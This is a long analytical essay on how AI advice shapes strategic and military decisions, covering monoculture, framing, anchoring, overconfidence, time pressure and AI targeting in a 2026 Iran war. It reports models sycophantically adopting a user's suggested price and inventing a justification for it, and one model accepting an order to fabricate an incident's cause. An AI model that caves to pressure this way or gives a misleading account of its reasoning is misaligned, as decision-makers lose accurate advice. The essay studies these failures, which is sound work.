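A tendency in AI recommendations that does little harm at one company may do more when a whole industry follows it. Suppose ten device makers each choose between making an expensive, distinctive scanner and a cheap, standard one. If each independently has a 60% chance of choosing the expensive scanner, there is a 99% chance that at least one will make a cheap one. If each follows a model that recommends the expensive scanner 95% of the time, that chance falls to 40%. If all ten make the expensive scanner, they might compete for the richer hospitals and leave poorer ones with no supplier, so advice that would have been good for any one company becomes bad when all of them follow it.

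In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) describe a similar danger for armies, "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that commanders who rely on similar systems lose the variety of outlook that helps them recognise deception and surprise. An opponent could also exploit this similarity. League and Dawson note that a state which knows what AI its adversary uses, and for which problems, may be better able to predict the adversary's decisions.

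Switching to another supplier's model may not change the advice much. Romasanta and colleagues found that most of their models favored the same side of most business questions, and all 11 models in the study by Trabelsi and colleagues overestimated AI. On whether states should acquire nuclear weapons, Jensen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of their eight models.

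However, they could distinguish 27 of the 28 pairs on how far to escalate a crisis. Solopova and colleagues found only moderate agreement among their six models, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Adding the students' choices lowered agreement only to 0.39, so the models agreed with one another barely more than with the students. The similarity of the advice seems to depend on the question, and the business questions may have produced such uniform answers partly because they contained so little detail.

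Users also add variety by bringing different facts, asking different follow-up questions and keeping different parts of the answer. In an experiment on evaluating start-ups, analyses by people who used an LLM varied more than analyses by people who didn't. But varied analyses can still end in the same recommendation. Ten companies might give different reasons for building the expensive scanner, which wouldn't help hospitals that need a cheap one.

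## How wording, numbers and tone change judgment

A plan that saves 200 of a factory's 600 jobs also cuts the other 400. Whoever writes the board paper, a person or an AI system, has to choose which way to describe it, and experiments on framing show that this choice can reverse which option most readers prefer.

### Lives saved and lives lost

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that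 nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university staff and doctors. Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 deaths for certain. Describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved changes the choice because it moves the reference point from everyone dying to nobody dying.

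One objection is that readers may not take the two descriptions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some may assume that a few of them will survive too. That would make the choice more reasonable, but a one-sided summary would be just as risky for a board.

The way a paper divides up decisions can matter as much as the adjectives it uses. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two choices on the same page. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common combination, picked by 73%, was the certain gain with the risky loss. Only 3% picked the risky gain with the certain loss. Combined, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the unpopular pair gives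 a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The unpopular pair is $10 better whatever happens, and all 86 people in another group who saw the totals chose it.

A planning system that writes one paper on the Brazilian factory and another on the company's debts could lead the medical device maker's directors into the same mistake. Each paper might be accurate and each decision sensible on its own, but the two decisions together might be worse than another pair the directors could have chosen.

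Conditional wording can also make a risky plan sound safe. Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 75% chance of ending with nothing in the first stage. Players who got past that stage would receive either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose before the game began. Most people (74%) chose the certain $30. Counting the first stage, however, the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When the researchers described it that way to another group, only 42% chose the $30. In a board paper, "once the regulator approves the scanner, the hospital contract guarantees €3 million" can have the same effect if approval is unlikely.

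### Military briefings rewritten by AI

Soldiers respond to framing too. In *Words Matter*, Konheim-Kalkstein and Pitman (2025) asked 173 West Point cadets to choose between a risky and a certain outcome. The cadets took the risk more often when the scenario emphasised losses. It made no difference whether the losses concerned people or the mission.

That experiment involved no AI, but *Shaping Choices* (2025), by Jang, Macedo Salas and McLaughlin, combined framing with AI-written text. In it, 274 undergraduates read about either a strike on a wanted man in a building that also housed civilians or an operation to clear explosives from a village. Some read only a version dense with military jargon, while others also read an AI simplification of it. The text gave the operation either a 50% likelihood of success or a 50% likelihood of failure, which are the same odds.

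Students rated military action as more desirable when they read about success (6.43 against 5.88, about a third of a standard deviation) and when they read the AI version rather than the jargon alone (6.48 against 5.74). But neither the framing nor the AI text changed how many chose to act. A yes-or-no answer is a coarse measure, so the study could have missed a small effect on choices.

The effect of the AI text is also hard to interpret. Students in that group read the scenario twice, once in each version, so familiarity may have made the operation more appealing. They did no better on the comprehension test, although the paper concludes that AI simplification improved comprehension. The paper also reports a lower mental workload for the AI text in its discussion but a higher one in its results. The workload averages are almost identical to those for desirability, which looks like a copying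 error. The framing result is more dependable because it agrees with decades of earlier work. It suggests that an AI system that habitually describes plans by their chance of success will make them look a little better than one that reports the chance of failure.

### Measuring the pull of a number

Numbers can be framed, but they can also act as anchors. Researchers measure the strength of an anchor by showing a high number to one group and a low number to another, then comparing the groups' own estimates:

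anchoring index = (average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the device maker circulates two versions of a draft budget. One group of managers sees a forecast of €4 million for Brazilian sales, and the other sees €10 million. The first group's own estimates average €6 million, and the second group's average €8.4 million. The index is (8.4 − 6) / (10 − 4), or 0.4, so each extra million in the draft raises the managers' average estimate by about €400,000. The index would be 0 if the draft had no influence, and 1 if the managers' estimates moved by as much as the forecast did.

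The index is closely related to the weight of advice. If every manager moves a share w of the way from their own view f to the number a, the final estimate is (1 − w)f + wa. When both groups start with the same average view, f cancels out and the index equals w. Unlike the weight of advice, the index doesn't require a first estimate from each person, so it works for people who saw the number before forming a view, as most readers of a board paper do.

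The choice of anchors affects the result, because people tend to discount absurd numbers. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman therefore first collected estimates from people who had seen no anchor, then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th.

Anchoring also affects professionals. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which judges considered a criminal case along with a demand for a sentence of either 34 or 12 months. Judges who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, which is about 36% of the difference between the two demands. The demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor, so it contained almost no information about the right sentence.

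As with the weight of advice, a high index indicates error only if people gave the number more weight than it warranted. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* became more accurate on average by giving weight to an AI's predictions, but it would be a mistake to give the same weight to a placeholder that an LLM used to fill a gap in a draft budget.

Researchers have also begun to measure anchoring in the models themselves. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) presents models with the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A sensible adviser would use only the number from the reliable source. As the title indicates, asking a model for several estimates does not reliably remove bias. Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. To illustrate this, *Preregistration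 for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested nine models with different instructions, anchors, questions and rules for handling unusual answers, which together made 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment.

### When a planner's own number comes back as advice

Planners often tell an AI system the figure they already have in mind. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested how this affects the advice by collecting about 350,000 price recommendations for a premium T-shirt. They gave two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, a product brief with costs, target margins and competitors' prices. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended $64 on average and GPT $57. In other trials, the brief included one more sentence, which said, for example, that an intern, a manager or the consultancy McKinsey had suggested a particular price.

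The researchers report how far each suggestion moved the recommendation, which is enough to calculate an anchoring index:

| Suggested prices | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% below and 20% above the model's usual price | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| About 55% below and 55% above | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 (below the unit cost) and $160 (a luxury price) | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Both models gave less weight to suggestions that made little economic sense, as a competent adviser would. Plausible numbers, which planners are also most likely to type, moved their recommendations most. The source also mattered. Claude lowered its recommended price by about $3 when a suggestion of $52 came from an intern and by about $8 when it came from McKinsey. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a consultancy's price may reflect research that the brief leaves out.

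A planner who tells an AI their own view and then treats its answer as a second opinion counts that view twice. Suppose a manager favours $78, mentions this to Claude and gets back a recommendation of about $70. Splitting the difference gives $74. If the manager hadn't mentioned the $78, Claude would probably have recommended $64, and splitting the difference would have given $71.

Repeating a question may not reveal that a suggestion has influenced the answer. When the suggested price was $65, Claude's usual answer, and was attributed to McKinsey, the share of answers at exactly $65 rose from 33% to 68%. A manager who asked ten times to check whether the advice was stable would see more agreement, although the model had no more evidence about T-shirts.

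Cohen and Hage-Youssef found a much larger effect when they let the model answer first and then challenged it. In each challenge, they asked whether the model was sure and repeated the suggested price and its source. When the suggestion was about 20% from its usual price, Claude switched to exactly the suggested price at least 97% of the time after one challenge. GPT did so 26% to 32% of the time after one challenge and almost 70% of the time after up to five. When the suggested price was $160, Claude accepted it in 13% of conversations after one challenge and 83% after five, while GPT never did.

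In one of these conversations, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it changed its answer to $160, although the brief hadn't changed, and explained that the cotton, certification and guarantee placed the shirt among luxury brands. A director who read only the final recommendation would find a coherent argument for it and no sign that the price had come from an intern.

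Claude resisted a $10 price far more often, and ended up accepting it in only 13% of conversations. This may be because the brief gave a unit cost of $12, which rules out $10, while a luxury price can be defended by redescribing the product. If so, strategic plans are exposed to this kind of pressure, because a single number seldom rules out their main claims.

The experiment is large enough that chance can't explain these results, but it covers one product and two small models, and planning teams would probably use larger ones. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it, partly because its answers were unreliable and partly because the suggested prices had little effect on them. Leaving it out makes the effect look more general than it may be. Because every challenge included a price, the results also don't show what a plain "Are you sure?" would do.

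### Flawed instructions

A planner can also give a model a flawed premise. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models three business cases, each with a deliberate flaw. One defined "broad market adoption" of a product meant to relieve global loneliness as 100 users in the first month. Another required the company to move half its bottle customers to a new format without selling fewer bottles. The last included an instruction to invent the cause of an incident so that a customer could have a report within seven days.

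| Flaw | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurdly low target | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Conflicting sales goals | Noted, then complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Order to fabricate a cause | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

The table has only one case for each kind of flaw, too few to rank the models. The researchers also call the bottle targets mathematically impossible, which is too strong, since new customers could replace the ones who switched. Still, three of the four models accepted the low target, the least dramatic flaw, so a harmless-looking mistake in a planning brief may be more likely to get past a model than an order to lie.

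Vague briefs may also make AI advice worse without making it look harder to carry out. Ozturk Birim and colleagues wrote 30 management tasks, each with three ambiguities, and had experts clear up some or all of them. Gemini then wrote a recommendation for every version. When the experts had resolved all the ambiguities, the score for keeping to the task's constraints rose from 3.2 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for how easy the advice looked to carry out hardly changed. The second finding is tentative because Claude did the scoring, and its scores for ease of action agreed least with those of 16 practising managers. It does fit the familiar experience of a tidy list of next steps making a plan look well founded even though its author had to guess what the board wanted.

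### Confident forecasts

Fluent advice may also affect how confident people are. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, consulted either ChatGPT or their peers, and then forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

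The researchers offer several explanations. ChatGPT relies on past trends and lacks the caution that emotion gives people, and its users may defer to it as an authority. People in a group also have to defend an optimistic forecast to colleagues. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Comparing ChatGPT with peers doesn't show whether its tone or its forecasts made people more confident.

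The study also tested forecasts for only one share. Suppose the price is $100, the peer groups forecast $102 and the ChatGPT users forecast $110. The peer groups would be more accurate if the price ended at $98, but the ChatGPT users would be if it ended at $115. Three hundred forecasts of one company's share are therefore much weaker evidence about accuracy than one forecast for each of 300 unrelated companies. The change in optimism is better supported, because it doesn't depend on what the share price did next.

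Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that LLMs forecasting share returns expected recent trends to continue, although individual shares' short-term returns tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic on average, with ranges that were too narrow. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that the models had these biases despite "knowing" the research on them, and that better prompts reduced the extrapolation only modestly. This makes the Nvidia result more believable, since managers who followed such forecasts for a fast-rising share would become more optimistic.

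For a planner, a range that is too narrow can do more damage than a central forecast that is slightly too high. If an AI system predicts Brazilian sales of €8 million to €10 million, the device maker might borrow enough to survive a year at €8 million. If the range should have been €4 million to €14 million, the central forecast was right, but the company could still run out of cash.

### A trial with 976 managers

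The best evidence on AI and confidence in strategy comes from *Beyond Black Boxes*, the trial with the food-waste start-up. All 976 managers first wrote a strategy of at least 250 words, estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it. They then revised it without AI, with GPT-4o or with the strategy copilot Aristotle, which sent requests either to a component that drafted strategies or to one that explained and coached. Aristotle also ran on GPT-4o, and both assistants had the same name and screen, so any difference between them came from how each organised its help.

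Two experts scored the strategies before and after revision without knowing which managers had used AI. The table shows how much more each measure rose among managers who used AI than among those who didn't.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate of success | +1.7 percentage points | +3.3 percentage points |
| Manager's confidence, from 1 to 7 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Quality rated by experts, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
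| Experts' estimate of success | +6.2 percentage points | −0.9 percentage points |

The two negative figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and GPT-4o's effect on managers' own estimates narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The effects on belief are also modest. Managers without AI raised their own estimates by about five points just by revising their work, which is more than either assistant added.

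Greater confidence is reasonable if the plan has improved. Strategies revised with GPT-4o improved, in the experts' judgment, by more than the users' optimism grew. Managers who used Aristotle also became more optimistic, but their strategies were on average no better than those of people working alone. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, who grew more confident although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, resemble the Aristotle users more than the GPT-4o users.

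The averages don't show how results differed between experienced managers and people with doctorates. Among managers with at least ten years' experience, Aristotle raised expert-rated quality by 0.42 points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.8. GPT-4o raised it by 0.20 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from Aristotle's gain. Among people with doctorates, GPT-4o seems to have helped more than Aristotle, raising the experts' estimate of success by 16 percentage points. So a company can't assume that the more specialised assistant will suit its best-qualified staff.

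According to the study's abstract, experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation". Yet confidence rose 0.39 points more among experienced managers who used Aristotle than among those without AI, a larger effect than in the full sample. The phrase is defensible only if it means their better strategies justified the increase.

Two experts' ratings are a limited test of quality, partly because well-organised writing can make a weak plan look stronger. Language models' scores for the same strategies matched the experts' ratings only loosely, though they also showed a small improvement with GPT-4o. The managers were paid online participants with no stake in the start-up and had only one session with the assistant.

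The trial took place in December 2024 with a version of GPT-4o from that August, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Those models would probably improve the strategies more. It is harder to predict whether managers' confidence would rise by more or less than the quality of their plans, because a better model also writes a more convincing case for a bad plan.

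## How speed changes the time left for judgment

Faster advice should give leaders more time to think. They lose that time if the organisation brings the deadline forward, the AI system also produces more proposals for them to examine each day, or a faster rival forces them to respond sooner.

### A ten-day planning cycle

Suppose the medical device maker takes ten days to respond when a foreign distributor comes up for sale. Staff spend six days on analysis and the directors deliberate for four. An AI system then cuts the analysis to one day.

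| | Analysis | Deliberation | Whole cycle | Deliberation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 days | 4 days | 10 days | 40% |
| With AI, same deadline | 1 day | 9 days | 10 days | 90% |
| With AI, deadline on day 5 | 1 day | 4 days | 5 days | 80% |
| With AI, deadline on day 3 | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 67% |

If the deadline stays, the directors have more than twice as long as before, enough to phone hospitals in Warsaw or ask for a second forecast. If the chief executive moves it to day five, they keep their four days, but deliberation now takes up 80% of the cycle. A manager who wants to speed things up further will try to shorten deliberation next, because halving it would save two days, while halving the analysis would save only half a day. That would leave the directors with less time than they had before the company bought the software, even though nobody had argued that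 they deliberated for too long.

The table also overstates the time the software saves, because someone has to check its work. If checking takes two days, the AI saves three days instead of five, and a deadline on day five leaves only two for deliberation. The company may also be tempted to consider more deals if each cycle is shorter. Two deals in ten days, with four days of deliberation each, would take eight of the directors' days. If the directors can spare only four, each deal gets only two days of deliberation.

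Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, promises to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36%. It refers to results from Thunderforge, the Pentagon's AI planning project, at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The figure is the vendor's own, and the advertisement gives no baseline. The wording is also ambiguous, because cutting planning time by 36% would turn ten days into 6.4, while planning 36% faster would turn them into about 7.4. Nor does the figure show whether the saved days came out of analysis or deliberation, or whether the plans were as good, which a commander would want to know.

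### Start-ups, a chatbot and a three-minute limit

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports an experiment that varied both time and AI advice. The researchers recruited 410 people online who had been responsible for business strategy at work, and analysed the answers of 348. Each participant watched pitch videos for two products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, listed the pros and cons of each from an investor's point of view, and picked the one they thought would be more successful. Vitaloop, a water bottle with a filter, had raised its money, delivered on time and gone on sale in ordinary shops. Tidee, a charging and storage accessory for power sockets, had done none of these.

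Some participants, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to use only the transcripts of the videos. Some participants had at most three minutes for each start-up, including watching the video, and 20 seconds for the final choice. The rest had no time limit.

| | No limit, no chatbot | No limit, chatbot | Limit, no chatbot | Limit, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
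| Picked the successful start-up | 62.1% | 65.9% | 54.3% | 64.8% |
| Categories covered, out of 20 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Score for feeling hurried | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Score for information overload | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Score for feeling that the analysis was their own | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

Each start-up had ten categories, such as costs, market size and value to the customer. Both the chatbot and the time limit clearly changed how people saw the problem. Chatbot users covered more categories, with fewer points on each. With the chatbot, the share of points about matters other than customers and marketing, such as costs and competition, rose from 17% to 42% without a time limit and from 13% to 30% with one. Chatbot users' lists also differed more from the average list, probably in part because broader lists have more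 room to differ. The time limit made lists narrower and more alike.

Neither factor significantly changed how well people predicted success, but the groups were small, so this is only limited evidence that the factors have no effect. Among hurried participants, those with the chatbot did 10.5 percentage points better than those without it. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from 4 points worse to 25 points better. The study would have needed about 340 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of 10.5 points. Everyone also judged the same two start-ups, so the result might differ with another pair.

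The good result for hurried chatbot users may also be slightly inflated. The researchers excluded 62 people, including 40 who misunderstood the task or left out essential answers, and the hurried chatbot group ended up the smallest. If that group lost more struggling participants than the others did, its score would be too high.

The researchers call their findings a cautionary case, and their figures on breadth support this better than their figures on accuracy. The chatbot more than doubled the number of subjects people considered when they had no time limit, but added only one when they had three minutes. A company that buys AI to help its directors consider more subjects could lose most of that benefit if it then uses the AI to shorten their meetings.

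Hurried chatbot users also felt the most rushed and overloaded of the four groups, and felt the least ownership of their analysis. They recalled an average of 1.4 points they had written themselves, compared with 2.0 for hurried people without the chatbot. This hardly matters for a choice between two gadgets, but a director who can't remember why the board chose Poland may not notice two years later that the reason no longer holds.

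### Soldiers with four seconds to decide

Military research on time pressure has used much shorter limits. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. In each scenario, they had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. Some scenarios had a clear answer. Others were dilemmas, in which attacking would kill enemies but might harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding back might cost the lives of allied troops.

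Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly didn't and 60% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of either the AI or the time limit on these rates. But participants felt less responsible when they had AI advice or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 71 when they had 4. In the dilemmas, the shorter limit lowered the average from 74 to 70.

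These are small changes on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the effect of time pressure supports the idea that hurried people rely too much on AI. But the paper doesn't report how often participants followed the advice, and someone can feel less responsible without following it more often.

In a study by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of automated advice. They caught fewer of the system's mistakes when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Shaw and Nave also found that hurried people were less likely to correct a faulty chatbot. Leaders whose planning cycle is cut from nine days to four may still have time to catch such mistakes, so these experiments can't show how many more they would miss.

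### A thousand targets in 24 hours

In the war with Iran, AI increased the number of proposals that reached people each day. The Maven Smart System used radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications to help identify targets, choose weapons and suggest courses of action. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this work, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). With Maven's help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours of starting their attack on 28 February 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

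A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That doesn't mean anyone approved a target in 86 seconds, because several people can review different targets at once. The time available for each check is:

minutes per check = (reviewers on duty × 1,440) / (targets per day × checks per target)

The 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. For 1,000 targets, the formula gives:

| Reviewers on duty around the clock | One person checks each target | Three people check each target |
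|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 48 minutes |

Keeping 50 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 150 people working eight-hour shifts. Extra analysts also don't give more time to an officer who has to approve every target personally. That officer would have 58 seconds for each target over a 16-hour day.

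Much of the review can also happen before a war starts. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that fixed targets normally come from a list that the US military has compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. People look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The pace of the first day is therefore weak evidence of how long anyone had studied a particular building.

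The daily pace affects review time much more directly for targets that staff find during the fighting, because reviewers can't examine them years in advance. By the White House's count, US forces struck over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare reports that after an attack, the system can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

### The school in Minab

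On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported at least 175. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), a US military investigation preliminarily found that American forces had carried out the attack.

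The explanations for it conflict. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post account in which one source said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target and didn't know whether US forces had confused the two.

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. They think AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake.

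Klare describes a preliminary assessment by US Central Command that also begins with an outdated map, which still showed the school as part of a military base. According to the assessment, the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Yet officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. O'Connor's later summary of press reports lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

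Some of these accounts are compatible. An analyst could have failed to update the map, software could have copied the error into a list of targets, and a reviewer could have trusted the list. If so, more time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check other evidence before approving the strike, since rereading the outdated record would not have revealed the error.

A quick internet search might have revealed the school. Checking 1,000 targets this way, at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. A military preparing a campaign of this size could probably spare that many people, so a shortage of time may not have been the main problem.

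The Pentagon has not published the evidence that could settle the matter. AP (2026) reported in July that the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also put off a related intelligence review. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor. Until the Pentagon discloses what Maven displayed about the building, who reviewed it and for how long, the strike can't be cited as proof of automation bias or as proof that AI would have done better.

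### Twenty seconds for each name

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses reports from 2023 and 2024 by the magazines +972 and Local Call about AI systems that the Israeli military allegedly used to find targets in Gaza. One anonymous source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, one of these systems, just to make sure the target was male. The magazines also reported that Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. Checking the target's sex would catch few of those errors.

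In a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, the Israeli military directly contradicted this account, denying that it used AI to identify terrorist operatives. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, but the rule doesn't show what analysts did in practice. Logs of how long each review lasted would be much better evidence.

If the source's account is accurate, the length of the working day doesn't explain the haste. He said he handled dozens of targets a day, and 60 reviews of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He may have had other duties, but the reports also suggest pressure from above. Sources said automation had raised production from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they generated. Another Lavender user said another 36,000 targets were always waiting. At ten minutes each, 30 reviewers working eight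 hours a day could have cleared that queue in 25 days.

Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced scarcity of time, because the organisation created it by expecting people to match the software's pace. An inherent scarcity comes from the situation itself, such as a missile already in flight. Commanders can relieve an induced scarcity by hiring reviewers, limiting the number of proposals or changing how they judge their staff.

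Hill and Gerras (2024), of the US Army War College, predict that if nobody relieves the pressure of a growing queue, people may bundle many small decisions into one approval, accept the AI's recommendations without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer cases reach them. All of these clear the queue while a human still appears to be in control. The argument is plausible but has little systematic evidence behind it. Hill and Gerras support it with press reports about Lavender and a scene from the comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two workers at a speeding conveyor belt hide chocolates in their clothes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses raised a similar concern before Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control.

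### What carries over from targeting to strategy

A board can also receive too many proposals, though the problem is milder there. Suppose an AI system helps the device maker's divisions send the board 40 investment proposals each quarter instead of ten. The directors might approve 30 of them in a single vote, or raise the amount managers can spend without board approval. Whoever drafted or ranked the proposals would then be making most of the decisions.

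A planning department praised for the number of plans it completes has a reason to hurry, just as targeting staff do when superiors count approved targets. An error in an old record can also spread through many plans at once. If the company's database wrongly lists a Brazilian licence as valid, faster software will write more plans that depend on that licence.

The figures in seconds don't apply to boards. A targeting officer makes many similar decisions in a day, while a board makes a few very different ones in a year and can usually postpone them. The Minab reviewers were also trying to establish whether the building was a school, which somebody could have checked with more time. More time doesn't settle a disagreement between directors about growth and safety in that way, but it lets them discover that they disagree.

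The war also shows that carrying out a plan quickly is different from choosing the right plan. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, argues that leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Targeting systems help find more things to strike, but they don't help judge whether striking them will achieve the war's aims. By July, Central Command's chief had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. But in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. A slower campaign might not have worked better, since the aims may have been impossible to achieve at any speed.

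Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that no one will check the results afterwards. Faster strategic decisions make checking harder because the results don't arrive any sooner. If a new market takes three years to show a profit or a loss, a company that enters one market a year will have entered three before it learns how the first turned out, and a company that enters four a year will have entered twelve. Even if the second company's directors had enough time to think about each entry, they could make the same mistake in all twelve.

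### When rivals set the pace

Competition can force an organisation to decide sooner than it would like. If the owner of the Polish distributor will sell to the first bidder who offers a fair price, and a rival can answer in five days, the device maker can't use the nine days its software freed for deliberation. If both companies then use AI to answer five days sooner, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time to notice that the distributor is in debt.

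Military leaders make a similar case for speed. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Amoroso and colleagues believe that fear of falling behind already influences the major powers' doctrines. Some of this pressure is real, because a commander who takes an hour longer than an opponent to move troops out of range may lose them.

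The case for deciding quickly is weaker for most strategic choices. If the directors gave up all four days of deliberation, a factory in Brazil that takes three years to build would open four days sooner, a saving of about 0.4%. A defence ministry choosing which ships to build for the 2040s would gain similarly little. Planners who feel rushed by a rival can therefore ask how much they would lose by taking the extra days, which may be a lot for a takeover bid but close to nothing for a factory.

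A leader facing a possible nuclear attack has little time to decide, since a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that it will recognise a launch sooner and leave more time for the decision. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to spend extra time verifying the alarm. AI can make mistakes that a person would not, and its reasoning is often hard to inspect. If the extra verification takes as long as the software saves, leaders gain no time for the decision.

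Leaders would need to verify alarms even from a very accurate system, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the system raises a false alarm once in ten years on average and never misses an attack, and the chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year. Over a thousand years it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so a leader who heard the alarm and knew nothing else should put the chance of a real attack at about 1%. If software recognised launches faster without reducing false alarms, the alarm would come a few minutes earlier, but the chance that it was real would still be about 1%. To gain time for the decision itself, leaders would also need a faster independent way to tell whether the missiles were there.

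## Whether people should keep the final choice

Wording can sway leaders, deadlines can rush them, and AI advice can make them more confident without improving their plans. An organisation might therefore get better results by letting the AI choose. This argument assumes that AI judges some matters better than experts do, and that people who can overrule it often make the result worse. If both are true, human control lowers the quality of decisions, and anyone who wants to keep it has to explain what other benefit it brings the organisation.

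### Where AI matches or beats experts

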